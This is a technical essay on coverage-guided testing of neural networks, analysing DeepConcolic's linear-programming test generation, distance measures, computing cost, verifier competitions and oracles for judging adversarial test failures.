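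Often this is the constraint on a neuron that has to switch. In the SS example, neuron 2,1 ends at the margin, −0.001. Similarly, a neuron that has to switch on ends up barely on. At (0.05, 0.05), neuron 2,3 has the value 0, so it counts as active but outputs 0. The test therefore meets the neuron coverage requirement without testing how that neuron affects later layers.

Minimal tests for different neuron pairs can also be the same input. For example, one SS input covers both (2,1; 3,1) and (2,1; 3,3), so it counts as two entries in the coverage score but adds only one new input.

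When the inputs are images, all tests derived from one seed are slightly altered copies of the same picture. The SS suite for the tenth network has 20,459 test pairs, but all the handwriting in them comes from the MNIST data. Sun and colleagues acknowledge in the 2019 version that test suites focused on adversarial examples are not effective for assessing a network's functional properties, meaning whether it does its intended job.

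Most of the variety in the tests has to come from the seeds, so it is sensible to draw seeds from every class and to limit how many tests come from any one image. A larger margin moves tests away from the seed more reliably than DeepConcolic's random lower bound does, and it also pushes switched neurons further past zero.

### Choosing a distance measure

Whether a perturbation is small depends on how the tester measures distance. The L∞ distance is the largest absolute change to any coordinate, and the L0 distance is the number of coordinates that change. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes, so it depends on both how many coordinates change and by how much.

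L1 is as easy to minimise as L∞. The program needs one variable tᵢ per coordinate in place of the single t, and the objective is the sum of the tᵢ. L0 is not linear, so minimising it requires a binary variable for each coordinate, set to 1 if the coordinate may change and 0 if it may not, which makes the problem a mixed-integer program.

The three measures give very different tests for the SS pair (2,1; 3,1) with a margin of 0.001. The last column shows the share of the fall in u31 that comes from switching off neuron 2,1.

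| Distance minimised | New input | Largest change | Coordinates changed | Share due to neuron 2,1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | (0.0198, −0.0802) | 0.0802 | 2 | 42% |
| L1 | (0, −0.001) | 0.1 | 2 | 98% |
| L0 | (0.1, −0.401) | 0.401 | 1 | 12% |

Many inputs tie under L0, since any b of −0.401 or lower works, and the table gives the one with the smallest change. It alters only one coordinate, but its L∞ distance is five times the minimum. Surprisingly, the L1 test's largest change is only about a quarter greater than the minimum, and the test isolates the effect of neuron 2,1 almost completely, as SS coverage is meant to do. This won't hold for every pair, but it shows that the test with the smallest L∞ distance isn't always the most informative.

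In the concolic paper, Sun and colleagues ran DeepConcolic with both L∞ and L0. They counted a test as adversarial only if it lay within 0.3 of a correctly labelled image under L∞, or differed from one by at most 100 pixels under L0. The table gives the share of adversarial tests and the smallest distance among them.

| Criterion | Dataset | L∞ rate | L∞ minimum | L0 rate | L0 minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
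| Neuron | MNIST | 13.93% | 0.0039 | 0.53% | 1 pixel |
| Neuron | CIFAR-10 | 0.79% | 0.0039 | 5.59% | 1 pixel |
| SS | MNIST | 0.02% | 0.1215 | not run | not run |
| SS | CIFAR-10 | 0.36% | 0.0039 | not run | not run |
| Neuron boundary | MNIST | 0.20% | 0.0806 | 0.09% | 1 pixel |
| Neuron boundary | CIFAR-10 | 7.71% | 0.0113 | 4.13% | 1 pixel |

The value 0.0039 is a single grey level, so some of these adversarial examples are as close to their original images as an ordinary image file allows. The SS results have no L0 figures because the L0 search took too much computation.

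Under neuron coverage, the MNIST network looks far worse than the CIFAR-10 network when distance is measured with L∞, but far better with L0. Sun and colleagues conclude that testers should examine coverage criteria under several distance measures, which seems right.

The distance measure may not explain the whole difference, though, because the two sets of results come from different optimisers and the two limits aren't equivalent. An L∞ limit of 0.3 allows every pixel to change by up to about 77 grey levels, whereas an L0 limit of 100 pixels allows changes to 13% of an MNIST image or 10% of a CIFAR-10 image. Changing one pixel from black to white gives the smallest possible L0 distance and the largest possible L∞ distance.

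The L∞ adversarial images from MNIST gradually reverse black and white, while the L0 images resemble DeepXplore's blacked-out images. L0 is the better choice if the tester is worried about dead pixels or marks on a lens. L∞ is better for faint changes across the whole image, such as sensor noise, and has the advantage of fitting into a linear program.

### Perturbation sizes on VGG16

On VGG16, Sun and colleagues used gradient search instead of linear programs. They sampled 2,000 pairs for SS coverage, each with one decision neuron and an arbitrary group of condition neurons. The group could contain at most 0.1%, 0.5% or 1% of the neurons in its layer.

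| Criterion | Largest condition group | Adversarial rate | Mean L∞ distance of adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS | 0.1% | 10.5% | smaller for finer groups, all under about 0.25 |
| SS | 0.5% | 13.6% | as above |
| SS | 1% | 14.6% | as above |
| SV with neuron boundary | 10% | 22.7% | 3.49 |

Smaller groups of neurons were associated with smaller perturbations, probably because all the neurons in a group must change sign together and a larger group needs a larger change to the input. The higher adversarial rates for larger groups are therefore only partly an advantage, since larger perturbations are more likely to change the label.

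The neuron boundary tests show this trade-off most clearly. Sun and colleagues report that pushing neurons past their boundaries required substantial changes to the input. These tests had the highest adversarial rate of the four kinds of test, but their mean distance was at least about 14 times that of the SS examples. The standard deviation, 3.88, is larger than the mean, so some perturbations must have been much larger than average. The condition groups were also up to ten times the size of the largest SS groups, so the boundary requirement may not account for the whole increase in distance.

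The MNIST pixels run from 0 to 1, and on that scale no two valid images can be 3.49 apart. The VGG16 inputs must therefore have used a wider scale, unless the search left the valid range. Sun and colleagues do not say which, but VGG16 commonly takes pixel values that span 255 units.

If that is the scale here, 3.49 is only about 1.4% of the range, and a distance of 0.25 is a quarter of one grey level. Rounding to whole grey levels would then turn a typical SS example back into its seed. The network could still take the unrounded example as input, but an ordinary image file couldn't store it. Either way, the VGG16 and MNIST distances are comparable only after each is divided by its pixel range.

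About half of the pixels differed in every adversarial example, even when the L∞ distance was small, so the same images would count as very large perturbations under L0. The gradient search stops when it finds a pair that meets the requirement and does not prove that no closer pair exists, so its distances may be larger than necessary.

### When a larger perturbation makes a better test

Minimizing the distance is the right objective when the tester wants to know how small a change can fool the network. For other purposes, it is often better to limit the distance, for example to the largest change at which the label is still beyond doubt, and use the objective for something else.

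The tester can isolate the condition neuron by capping t and minimising the changes in the outputs of the other neurons in its layer. This is still a linear program. In the SS example, a cap of 0.1 gives (0, −0.001), the same input as minimising L1. The tester can also push the switched neurons as far past zero as the cap allows, so that rounding does not switch them back and a newly active neuron has some effect on later layers.

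A larger change can also be more realistic. Brightening a photograph by 0.2 changes every pixel by 0.2, but a person would still give it the same label. A tester can restrict the linear program to such changes by requiring xᵢ = sᵢ + g for every pixel i, where the single variable g is the change in brightness. This constraint is linear, and it works as long as no pixel goes beyond its limits. But because g now determines the values of all 784 pixels, many coverage requirements that were easy to meet will have no solution.

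Neuron boundary coverage may require large perturbations, because unusual neuron values can require unusual inputs. The seed's label may no longer apply to an input that far from the seed, so a person should check any image that the network appears to misclassify.

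## Computing cost and the networks it allows

Solving one linear program for a small digit classifier takes less than a second. But a full test suite can require more than 100,000 linear programs, and each one grows with the number of inputs and neurons it encodes.

### The size and time of one call

Sun and colleagues measured LP calls on three of their ten networks. They chose neuron pairs at different depths and averaged the solving time over 100 runs. The table gives their figures for the tenth network, along with the number of pairs at each depth.

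| Layers of the pair | Pairs | Variables | Constraints | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hidden 1 and 2 | 4,180 | 862 | 3,290 | 0.49 |
| hidden 2 and 3 | 4,070 | 917 | 3,400 | 0.71 |
| hidden 3 and 4 | 7,252 | 991 | 3,548 | 0.75 |
| hidden 4 and 5 | 7,350 | 1,089 | 3,744 | 0.82 |
| hidden 5 and output | 750 | 1,164 | 3,894 | 0.94 |

Two short formulas reproduce the published sizes. Let p be the number of input coordinates and h the number of hidden neurons up to and including the condition neuron's layer. Then

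variables = p + h + 2

constraints = 4p + 2(h + 1)

The two extra variables are the decision neuron's value and the distance t. Each pixel has two distance constraints and two range limits, and each neuron has an equation and a sign condition. This breakdown was reconstructed by arithmetic, but it matches all twelve rows that Sun and colleagues published for the three networks.

Even in the deepest program, the pixels account for 3,136 of the 3,894 constraints. The program is easier to solve than this count suggests, because half of the pixel constraints are limits on a single variable (0 ≤ x ≤ 1), which LP solvers usually handle separately with little computation.

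Sun and colleagues describe the growth with depth as linear, which is true of the linear program's size. From the first row to the last, the solving time nearly doubles while the number of constraints rises by only 18%, so the constraint count does not predict solving time well.

### What a whole suite costs

The published times are for single calls, so the time for a full SS run has to be estimated. In the tenth network, the tests covered 20,459 of 23,602 pairs. The average call takes 0.72 seconds, weighted by the number of pairs at each depth. Rounding up to 0.8 seconds allows for the uncovered pairs, which tend to lie deeper.

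If each covered pair needed only one linear program, the covered pairs took about 4.5 hours. Each of the 3,143 uncovered pairs used all 40 of its seeds, which adds 125,720 programs and about 28 hours. The total is then roughly 32 hours, 86% of which was spent on pairs that produced no test.

The estimate assumes that a program with no solution takes as long as one with a solution, and it leaves out the time to build the programs. The figure for the successes is a minimum, and it would rise to about 23 hours if covered pairs needed five seeds on average.

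Under the same assumptions, SS coverage of all ten networks takes about 92 hours of solving, which a laptop can do in four days. With a fixed set of seeds, no linear program depends on another's result, so the work is easy to run in parallel. Eight processes on a larger machine could finish the tenth network in about four hours.

### Solving fewer programs

Sun and colleagues' main shortcut is to pair each decision neuron with only the ten condition neurons whose connecting weights have the largest absolute values. They reason that these neurons are likely to have the most influence.

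The tenth network has 312 decision neurons, so its list shrinks from 23,602 pairs to 3,120. The tests covered 2,806 of these, or about 90%, compared with 86.7% of the full list. Across the ten networks, Sun and colleagues found similar coverage and adversarial rates with and without the shortcut. They suggest using it as a fast first pass, or even a substitute for full SS coverage.

The shortcut can leave neurons out. If the tester kept only the largest weight for each decision neuron in the toy network, the pairs would be (2,2; 3,1), (2,2; 3,2) and (2,3; 3,3). Neuron 2,1 would appear in none of them, so a suite could score 100% without activating it. Full SS coverage on a shortened list therefore no longer guarantees full neuron coverage. Weights are also an imperfect measure of influence, since a neuron with a small weight can contribute more than one with a large weight if its output is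 large enough.

Random sampling has no such bias. A random sample of 1,000 pairs from the tenth network would estimate its SS coverage to within about two percentage points, with 95% confidence. Sampling leaves the other pairs untested, so it is more useful for estimating coverage than for generating a full set of tests.

VS and VV need the least computation when the condition neuron has no value function, because they then need only one test per decision neuron. The table compares the options for the tenth network at 0.8 seconds per call, again assuming one linear program per success and 40 per failure.

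| Requirements | Successes | Failures | Programs | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS, all pairs | 20,459 | 3,143 | 146,179 | 32 hours |
| SS, ten largest weights | 2,806 | 314 | 15,366 | 3.4 hours |
| SS, 1,000 random pairs | about 867 | about 133 | about 6,200 | 1.4 hours |
| VV | 293 | 19 | 1,053 | 14 minutes |
| VS | 312 | 0 | 312 | 4 minutes |

Failures take up most of the time in every row except the last. Ruling out impossible pairs in advance or trying fewer seeds may therefore save more time than using a faster solver. Bastani and colleagues' iterative constraint solving should also help with the remaining linear programs.

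### Convolution and pooling

Each neuron in a convolutional layer has the usual linear equation, with the weights from outside its patch of the previous layer set to zero. Batch normalisation is also linear after training, when it rescales values by constants. The shortcut connections in residual networks are linear too, since they add an earlier layer's values to a later one's.

The difficulty is the number of neurons. The Fashion-MNIST network in the DeepConcolic tutorial takes 784-pixel inputs, as the digit classifiers do, but its first convolutional layer has 21,632 neurons. The whole network has 26,916 ReLU neurons, about 71 times as many as the 378 in the tenth digit classifier.

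With the encoding described earlier, max-pooling adds one equation for the largest value in each 2 by 2 window and three inequalities to keep the other values from exceeding it. These inequalities confine the new input to a smaller region, because the same neuron must keep the largest value in every window. The tester can drop the inequalities for any window whose four neurons are all inactive, since all four values are then zero. Average pooling is linear, so it needs no such inequalities.

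Berthier and colleagues report that SS programs for the Fashion-MNIST network typically had more than 100,000 constraints, about 26 times as many as the deepest program for the tenth digit classifier. Counting three constraints per ReLU neuron and four per pooling window gives about 109,000 for a decision neuron in the network's 100-neuron dense layer, which agrees with their figure. (The third constraint per neuron arises if the tool keeps separate variables for u and v.)

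Ten attempts took just under 15 minutes with CPLEX, or up to 90 seconds each. The first successful test raised coverage by 0.00086207%, which implies about 116,000 requirements if that test met only one. Attempting every requirement once could take four months. Linear programming still works on a network of this size, but full SS coverage isn't a realistic goal.

### Large images

The inputs alone make the programs large for photographs. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so a program that lets all of them change has about 602,000 constraints on the inputs. VGG16 takes images of this size, and its first convolutional layer has 64 feature maps of 224 by 224, or about 3.2 million neurons. An SS program with its condition neuron in that layer would add 6.4 million constraints.

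A tester can shrink the program by letting only part of the image change, such as a patch of 20 by 20 pixels, which has 1,200 colour values. The filters in VGG16's first layer are 3 by 3, so the patch can affect only 22 by 22 positions in each feature map, or 30,976 neurons in all. The layer's other neurons keep their seed values and need no constraints. That leaves about 67,000 constraints, fewer than in the Fashion-MNIST programs.

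The affected area grows with every layer, so this works best in layers near the input. It also excludes changes elsewhere in the image, so the linear program may have no solution, or only one with a larger change to some pixel.

### The gradient search

For VGG16, Sun and colleagues gave up linear programming and searched with gradients. For one neuron pair and one criterion, the 2019 procedure works as follows:

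1. Take an input x1 from the dataset.
2. Create a second input x2 with the fast gradient sign method, which also supplies the first step size.
3. If x1 and x2 meet the requirement, return them.
4. Otherwise, adjust the step size by binary search and check the conditions on the neurons outside the pair. If x2 violates any of them, it has probably moved too far, so step back towards x1. If it violates none, the pair itself has not changed enough, so step further away.
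5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a fixed number of times, then start again with another x1.

For the SS pair (2,1; 3,1) in the toy network, the search starts from the seed (0.1, 0). At (0.067, −0.033), neurons 2,2 and 2,3 have kept their states but neuron 2,1 is still on, so the search moves further from the seed. At (0.05, 0.05), neurons 2,2 and 2,3 have both switched, so it moves back toward the seed.

Each step needs only a forward and a backward pass through the network, as in training. The method doesn't have to store millions of constraints, and it runs well on a graphics processor (GPU). Sun and colleagues used it to reach more than 90% SS coverage on their CIFAR-10 network.

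The search is not guaranteed to find the nearest input, or to find any suitable input even when one exists close to the seed. Sun and colleagues say that it works only when a suitable x2 lies along the direction it searches.

The search direction depends little on the neuron pair. Sun and colleagues' pseudocode follows the gradient of the network's output and uses the test condition only to decide whether to step forwards or back, although they describe that condition as the search's objective.

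The toy network shows how this can fail. With the output scores assumed in the previous section, a step that increases the classification error lowers a and raises b. Any rise in b switches neuron 2,2 off, which SS coverage of this pair forbids. Moving the opposite way along the same line never switches neuron 2,1. The linear program finds a partner just over 0.08 away. The real search recomputes the gradient as it goes and may leave the line, but it would head for that partner only by luck.

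### What verifiers can handle

Sun and colleagues' remark that constraint-solving methods can handle only a few hundred hidden neurons was fair for exact solvers in 2018, but it no longer holds. The best evidence comes from an annual competition, which *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes. For each problem, a tool receives a network, a property and a time limit, and must either prove the property or find an input that violates it.

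The table lists some of the networks in the 2025 competition.

| Benchmark | Network | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | fully connected, 300 neurons | 13,000 | 5 |
| CORA | fully connected, seven layers of 250 neurons | 575,000 and 1.1 million | 784 and 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100 | residual, 17 and 19 convolutional layers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| VGG16 | convolutional with max-pooling | 138 million | 150,528 |
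| ViT | vision transformers, two and three layers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |

Sun and colleagues had in mind problems like ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. The original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025 the time limit was 116 seconds per property.

These are the sizes of the problems set, and the tools did not necessarily solve every problem for each network listed. Size is also only a rough measure of difficulty. The VGG16 properties range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values, and one image-generation benchmark has networks with up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs that can vary. Some networks, including the CIFAR-100 ones, were trained to be easier to verify, so an ordinary network of the same size could be much harder.

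The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 problems in the main track, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound. Linear bounds are tighter than the fixed ranges used earlier to find impossible requirements, because they depend on the input. If a ReLU's input u lies between L and U, with L negative and U positive, its output satisfies

αu ≤ v ≤ U(u − L)/(U − L)

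for any α between 0 and 1, and the tool adjusts α to get the tightest result. With L = −1 and U = 1, for example, v is at most (u + 1)/2.

If the bounds don't settle the question, the tool picks an undecided neuron and computes tighter bounds for its active and inactive cases separately. It therefore fixes the activation pattern one neuron at a time and only as far as the proof requires, whereas an LP test generator fixes its whole prefix at once. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on this combination of bounding and splitting, run on GPUs.

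A tester could use such a verifier on the pairs that linear programs leave uncovered. The tester would cut the network off at the decision neuron, add the condition layer's pre-activation values to the outputs, and have the verifier search for an input within a set distance of the seed that gives every output the required sign. The verifier would not have to keep the seed's activation pattern in earlier layers, so a proof that no such input exists would hold for every pattern within that distance.

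With a limit of 100 seconds per problem, as in the CIFAR-100 benchmark, the tenth network's 3,143 uncovered pairs could still take up to 87 hours for a single seed.

Rounding also remains a problem for verifiers. In the 2025 competition, some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another, and the organisers scored the results a second time with a tolerance of one millionth.

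### Smooth activations

The linear program depends on the ReLU having two straight pieces. A leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to zero, also has two, so the method works with it after a minor change. Many current networks, including most large language models, use smooth activation functions instead.

GELU, a common activation function, multiplies its input u by the probability that a standard normal variable is less than u. It gives 0.841 at u = 1, 1.954 at u = 2 and 2.996 at u = 3. If it were linear over that range, the middle value would be the average of the other two, 1.919. Its slope changes continuously, so fixing which neurons are positive doesn't make the network affine.

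Sun and colleagues say their method also applies to sigmoid activations, which are also smooth. That is plausible for the gradient search, but the linear program has no equation for a sigmoid. They would also need to replace their definition of an active neuron, u = v, because a sigmoid's output equals its input at only one point.

A tester can adapt the linear program to a smooth activation function by approximating the curve with short straight pieces and fixing the piece that each neuron occupies at the seed. For GELU, pieces 0.5 wide keep the error at each neuron below 0.025, and pieces 0.1 wide keep it below 0.001. But narrower pieces leave the input less room to move, so more programs will have no solution. The errors can grow from layer to layer, so the tester has to check every result on the real network.

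Verifiers instead enclose the curve between two straight lines, which gives a relaxed problem. α,β-CROWN does this for functions such as the sigmoid and tanh, and can split their ranges as it does for ReLUs. If the relaxed problem has no solution, neither does the original. A solution to the relaxed problem may not correspond to any real input, so a test generator would still need to check it.

### Attention and language models

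Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have a second source of non-linearity. An attention layer computes three vectors for each position in the text, a query, a key and a value, and all three are linear in the layer's input. The output at position i is

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · valueⱼ

where the weights aᵢⱼ come from the products queryᵢ · keyⱼ. Both factors in each product depend on the input, so if there are no constant terms, doubling the input quadruples the product. The softmax function then turns the products into weights using exponentials, and the layer multiplies these weights by the values, which depend on the input too. Replacing every smooth activation with a ReLU would leave all of this non-linear.

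Fixing the attention weights at their values for the seed input would make the attention layer linear. But the real weights change with the input, so the linear program would describe the network accurately only very close to the seed.

The ViT benchmark's designers had to simplify transformers for verification. They cut the number of layers and attention heads, and replaced layer normalisation, which divides by a quantity that depends on the input, with batch normalisation. The two models classify about 60% and 62% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the properties to be verified allow each pixel to change by only one grey level. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* lists generalising test methods across tasks and models as an open challenge.

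Language models also take discrete input. A linear program can change the numbers that represent a word, but the result will rarely match any word in the vocabulary.

The method suits a small ReLU classifier that works on a language model's output. The safeNLP benchmark in Kaulen and colleagues' report has two. A language model turns each sentence into a vector, and a classifier with 30 inputs, 128 hidden ReLU neurons and two outputs sorts the vectors into two classes. One classifier detects questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical queries. By the formulas above, an SS program for such a classifier has only 160 variables and 378 constraints, and there are 256 neuron pairs to cover.

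The benchmark's designers also offer a way to keep the inputs realistic. They rewrite each sentence in several ways that preserve its meaning, then take the smallest box that contains the resulting vectors. A tester could use the sides of this box as the input limits, in place of the 0 and 1 that limit a pixel. Not every point in the box corresponds to a sentence, so the tester would still need to find a text that matches a misclassified vector before counting it as a fault that a user could trigger.

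## Deciding whether a generated test shows a bug

A generated input may switch exactly the neurons it was meant to switch, but it exposes a fault only if the network gives it the wrong label. The tester therefore needs an oracle, the software-testing term for a rule that determines the right label.

### The rule and its blind spots

The ideal oracle would be a person who labels every generated input. Sun and colleagues rule this out because there are far too many possible inputs, and they take the label from the seed instead. If s is a correctly labelled seed and x is the new input, the test fails when

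‖x − s‖∞ ≤ b and label(x) ≠ label(s)

where label(x) is the network's answer for x and b is a distance limit that the tester chooses. (In the 2018 text, the formula for the matching safety requirement has an inequality sign where it needs an equals sign. As printed, a network would be safe only if it mislabelled every input near a seed.)

The rule assumes that the true label is the same everywhere within distance b of the seed. Where the true label does change, a network that gives the correct new label fails the test, and a network that keeps the old label passes.

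The oracle also can't detect mistakes on ordinary data. The network must classify each seed correctly, so the images it misclassifies, up to 3% of the validation set in the ten-network study, are never used as seeds. The oracle can miss labelling errors in the dataset too. If a sloppy 4 is labelled as a 9 and the network has learned that label, slightly altered copies of the image will pass as long as the network classifies them as 9s.

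DeepConcolic's oracle has another gap. In the concolic paper, Sun and colleagues compare the network's label for the test with its label for the nearest reference input, and assume the second label is correct. If the network mislabels the reference, the test passes when the network repeats the mistake and fails when the network labels the test correctly. The tester can prevent this by removing misclassified inputs from the reference set.

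### How large the distance limit can be

If pixels run from 0 to 1, a b of 0.5 or more is clearly too large. An image with every pixel at 0.5 is within that distance of every possible image, so being that close doesn't guarantee that two images share a label.

How far a generated test can safely differ from the original image depends on the image's contrast. The DeepConcolic experiments let each pixel change by at most b = 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, for both MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. Within that limit, a pure white stroke stays at 0.7 or above and a black background at 0.3 or below, so a sharply drawn digit should still be legible. A photograph can have much less contrast. If all its values lie between 0.2 and 0.8, a uniform grey rectangle is within 0.3 of it. Failures near the limit therefore deserve more suspicion on CIFAR-10.

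### Results for the ten networks

The table gives the lowest and highest values across the ten digit classifiers. The last column gives the total number of failing pairs for all ten, estimated from the published rates and suite sizes.

| Criterion | Coverage | Adversarial rate | Adversarial pairs in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS | 86.7–100% | 5.8–18.9% | about 10,700 |
| VS | 99.1–100% | 5.0–15.8% | about 160 |
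| SV | 98.3–100% | 2.4–6.7% | about 4,900 |
| VV | 93.9–100% | 4.5–21.1% | about 200 |

The method produces inputs that change every network's answer under every criterion, but the rates are harder to interpret.

The adversarial example rates under VS and VV come from very few tests. For the first network, 20 of 95 VV tests failed (21.1%), as did 15 of 95 VS tests (15.8%). A difference of five failures is too small to show that one criterion finds adversarial examples more reliably than the other.

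The denominator of the adversarial rate is also in doubt. Sun and colleagues define the rate as a share of the test pairs in the suite, but the VV figures don't fit that definition on any of the five networks with incomplete VV coverage. On the tenth network, for example, the published 4.5% matches 14 failures divided by all 312 decision neurons. Dividing by the 293 tests would give 4.8%, and no whole number of failures out of 293 gives 4.5%. If the SS rates have the same problem, the tenth network's 5.8% should be about 6.7%.

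More importantly, the rate counts test pairs, not distinct faults. A seed near the border between two labels can produce failing tests for hundreds of neuron pairs, perhaps all with the same wrong label. The tenth network's SS suite contains about 1,200 failing pairs, which could come from a few dozen seed images or many hundreds. The published results don't include that number.

Bastani and colleagues avoid this problem by counting images. They define the robustness ρ of an image as the distance to its nearest adversarial example, and derive two statistics from it:

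- **Adversarial frequency:** the share of images for which ρ ≤ ε, where ε is the largest distance of interest.
- **Adversarial severity:** the average ρ among those images. A lower average is worse, because the adversarial examples are closer.

Each image counts once, however many adversarial examples surround it. A tester can calculate both statistics from a coverage suite by keeping only the closest failing test for each seed. The results will underestimate the frequency, because the coverage programs don't search for the nearest adversarial example.

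### Reading the distance curve

In the ten-network study, the distance limit b was deliberately set "large enough" to exclude few pairs, if any. The published rate is therefore close to the share of pairs whose two labels differ, regardless of distance. It can include inputs so far from their seeds that a person would no longer recognise the digit.

To show how many failures are close, Sun and colleagues plot a distance curve. The horizontal axis is the L∞ distance between the seed and the test. The height of the curve at distance d is F(d), the percentage of adversarial examples that lie within d of their seeds. Multiplying this by the overall rate R gives the adversarial rate for a real distance limit:

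rate within d = R · F(d)

Counting only the adversarial examples within a distance limit can reverse the ranking of two networks. Suppose 10% of network A's tests produce adversarial examples, and 20% of those are within 0.1. For network B, the figures are 5% and 60%. At a limit of 0.1, 2% of A's tests fail and 3% of B's do, so B does worse even though its overall rate of adversarial examples is lower.

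Sun and colleagues treat a curve that stays low at small distances as a sign of robustness, since it takes a larger change to fool the network. That is reasonable for comparing the severity of failures. But every curve ends at 100% however many failures there are, so readers also need the overall failure rate.

A curve can also be low because each linear program finds the nearest input that meets a coverage requirement, which may be much further away than the nearest adversarial example. A network whose neurons are hard to switch would therefore have distant tests and a low curve, even if other methods could find adversarial examples with tiny changes.

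The paper plots curves for three of the ten networks, and only for SS coverage. For the other networks and criteria, readers can't tell from the published rates how many failures would remain under a sensible limit.

DeepConcolic's results suggest that the distance limit could matter a great deal. With b = 0.3, 0.02% of its SS tests on an MNIST network were adversarial. The lowest SS rate in the ten-network study is almost 300 times as high. But the two studies used different networks and seeds, and the DeepConcolic run covered only some of the neurons, so the limit may account for only part of the gap.

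### The random baseline

To check whether random testing would do as well, Sun and colleagues picked one test image for each of the ten networks. They drew 100,000 random inputs around each image, changing every pixel by at most 0.1. They found adversarial examples for only one network.

This comparison is weak evidence for the method, mainly because random noise is a very poor attack. Suppose a score depends equally on all 784 pixels. If every pixel changes by 0.1 in the most harmful direction, the 784 effects add up, while the effects of random changes mostly cancel out. The largest possible change in the score is √(3 · 784), or about 48, times the standard deviation of the change caused by random noise. The best of 100,000 random samples should reach only about 4.4 standard deviations, or 9% of the largest possible change.

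The conditions were also unequal. The linear programs could use many seeds, had no limit of 0.1, and had far more computing time. The full SS suite takes an estimated 32 hours, whereas running 100,000 inputs through the tenth network takes about 8 billion multiplications, which a laptop can do in seconds. The two results can't be compared directly either, because the random result is a count of images and the adversarial rate is a share of pairs.

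A fair comparison would run the coverage program against a gradient attack such as projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps towards a wrong label and pulls the input back within the distance limit after each one. Both methods would get the same seeds, distance limit and computing time. The tester would round the resulting images to valid pixel values and then plot, for each distance, the share of seeds with at least one adversarial example. The gradient attack would probably succeed on more seeds because, unlike the coverage program, it searches for a wrong label.

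The closest published result is for the LP search by Bastani and colleagues, which aims for a wrong label. It found adversarial examples for over five times as many images as L-BFGS, an earlier optimisation method, when both aimed for the same wrong label and took about the same time per image. This is good evidence that searching one linear region can be effective, but not that coverage requirements help. They also compared the LP search with a gradient attack, but that attack took only one step, so the result doesn't show how the LP search would compare with a modern attack.

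The published comparison of DeepConcolic with DeepXplore shows a few adversarial images from each tool but doesn't count how many each one found. Even a count would need careful interpretation, because DeepXplore uses its oracle to guide the search, while DeepConcolic applies its oracle only to the finished tests.

### Checking a failing test

If the network labels a generated input differently from the original, that is only a candidate bug. A few checks, done from easiest to hardest, rule out most false positives.

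The tester should first run both the seed and the test on the deployed network, with the numerical precision and preprocessing that users will get. The solver places many tests right at the boundary where a neuron switches on or off, so a small rounding difference can undo the switch. The tester should record the neuron states and the labels separately, because a test whose switch is undone no longer counts towards coverage but is still adversarial if the network labels it wrongly.

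The next step is to round the test to valid pixel values and run it again. Bastani and colleagues found that the network often classified adversarial examples correctly once they were rounded. They therefore required the wrong label's score to beat every other score by a margin. A margin of 3.0 eliminated the problem for their LP search. For L-BFGS they used a margin of only 0.15, because the method found far fewer examples with a larger one. At that margin, rounding still eliminated 8.3% of the adversarial examples L-BFGS found on the MNIST training images.

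The earlier rounding calculation for neurons also gives a safe margin for scores. Rounding can change the difference between two scores by at most 1/510 of the sum of the absolute values of that difference's coefficients. If one score leads another by more than this, rounding can't reverse their order, provided the rounded image stays in the same region. Coverage programs usually don't constrain the scores, so the tester has to measure the lead afterwards.

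The tester should then confirm that every value lies within its permitted range. The linear program enforces the range only if the limits use the right scale. Many image classifiers subtract an average from each pixel and divide by a standard deviation before the first layer. If the linear program works on those converted values, limits of 0 and 1 no longer match the valid pixel range.

### Is the input valid?

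An input can pass all these checks and still make no sense. In the concolic paper, a test is valid if it lies within b of some reference input. The oracle relies on the same assumption, so this criterion can't serve as an independent check.

Berthier and colleagues describe an optional stage in DeepConcolic after the distance check, in which one or more post-filters reject inputs that break rules a distance can't express. These filters are most useful for data other than images. Their human activity dataset describes each phone recording with 561 numbers, and such numbers can depend on one another. For example, if one number is a signal's average and another is its maximum, the average can't exceed the maximum in a real recording. This rule is linear, so the tester can also add it to the linear program to avoid generating inputs that break it.

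For images, the most reliable check is to ask people. They should see the generated image without the seed or either label, and be allowed to answer "can't tell". Mixing in some unaltered images shows how often the same people disagree with the dataset's labels. At ten seconds per image, one person could label the tenth network's failing SS tests, about 1,200 of them, in a little over three hours.

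A random sample is often enough to estimate what share of the failing tests are invalid. If people reject 20 out of 200 sampled tests, the share is about 10%, give or take four percentage points.

For larger suites, a model of the data can screen the tests first. For example, the tester can train a second network to compress and reconstruct ordinary inputs, then set aside any test that it reconstructs badly. The tester should choose the threshold for rejection by comparing the model's results with people's judgments. The model can reject rare but genuine inputs, which may be the ones worth testing, and it can accept an ordinary-looking image whose true label has changed.

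Neither the ten-network study nor the concolic paper measures how often people would reject the generated inputs. The adversarial rates are therefore best read as rates of label changes, an unknown share of which are bugs.

### Counting distinct failures

The remaining failures will include many near-duplicates. A simple way to group them is by seed and wrong label, so that fifty altered copies of one image of a 4 that the network misclassifies as a 9 count as a single finding.

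Linear regions allow a stricter test of whether two failures are duplicates. Suppose two failing inputs have the same activation pattern and the same wrong label. Within their region, the conditions for that label to win are linear, so the inputs that satisfy them form a convex set. Every point on the line segment between the two failing inputs therefore gets the same wrong label. If both inputs lie within b of the same seed, so does the whole segment. The two inputs belong to the same connected set of failures, and the tester can safely keep only the one closer to the seed.

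Grouping tests by region never merges separate patches of wrong answers, but it can split one patch into several. A patch may extend across thousands of regions, and tests on either side of a region boundary would count separately. Grouping by seed and wrong label is usually better for a summary, and grouping by region is useful when choosing which examples to keep.

### Retraining on the failures

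The obvious use for adversarial examples is to add them to the training data with their correct labels. Bastani and colleagues did this by searching for an adversarial example near each training image and then continuing training at a lower learning rate. In a second round, they again searched only around the original images, so that the new examples wouldn't drift away from real data.

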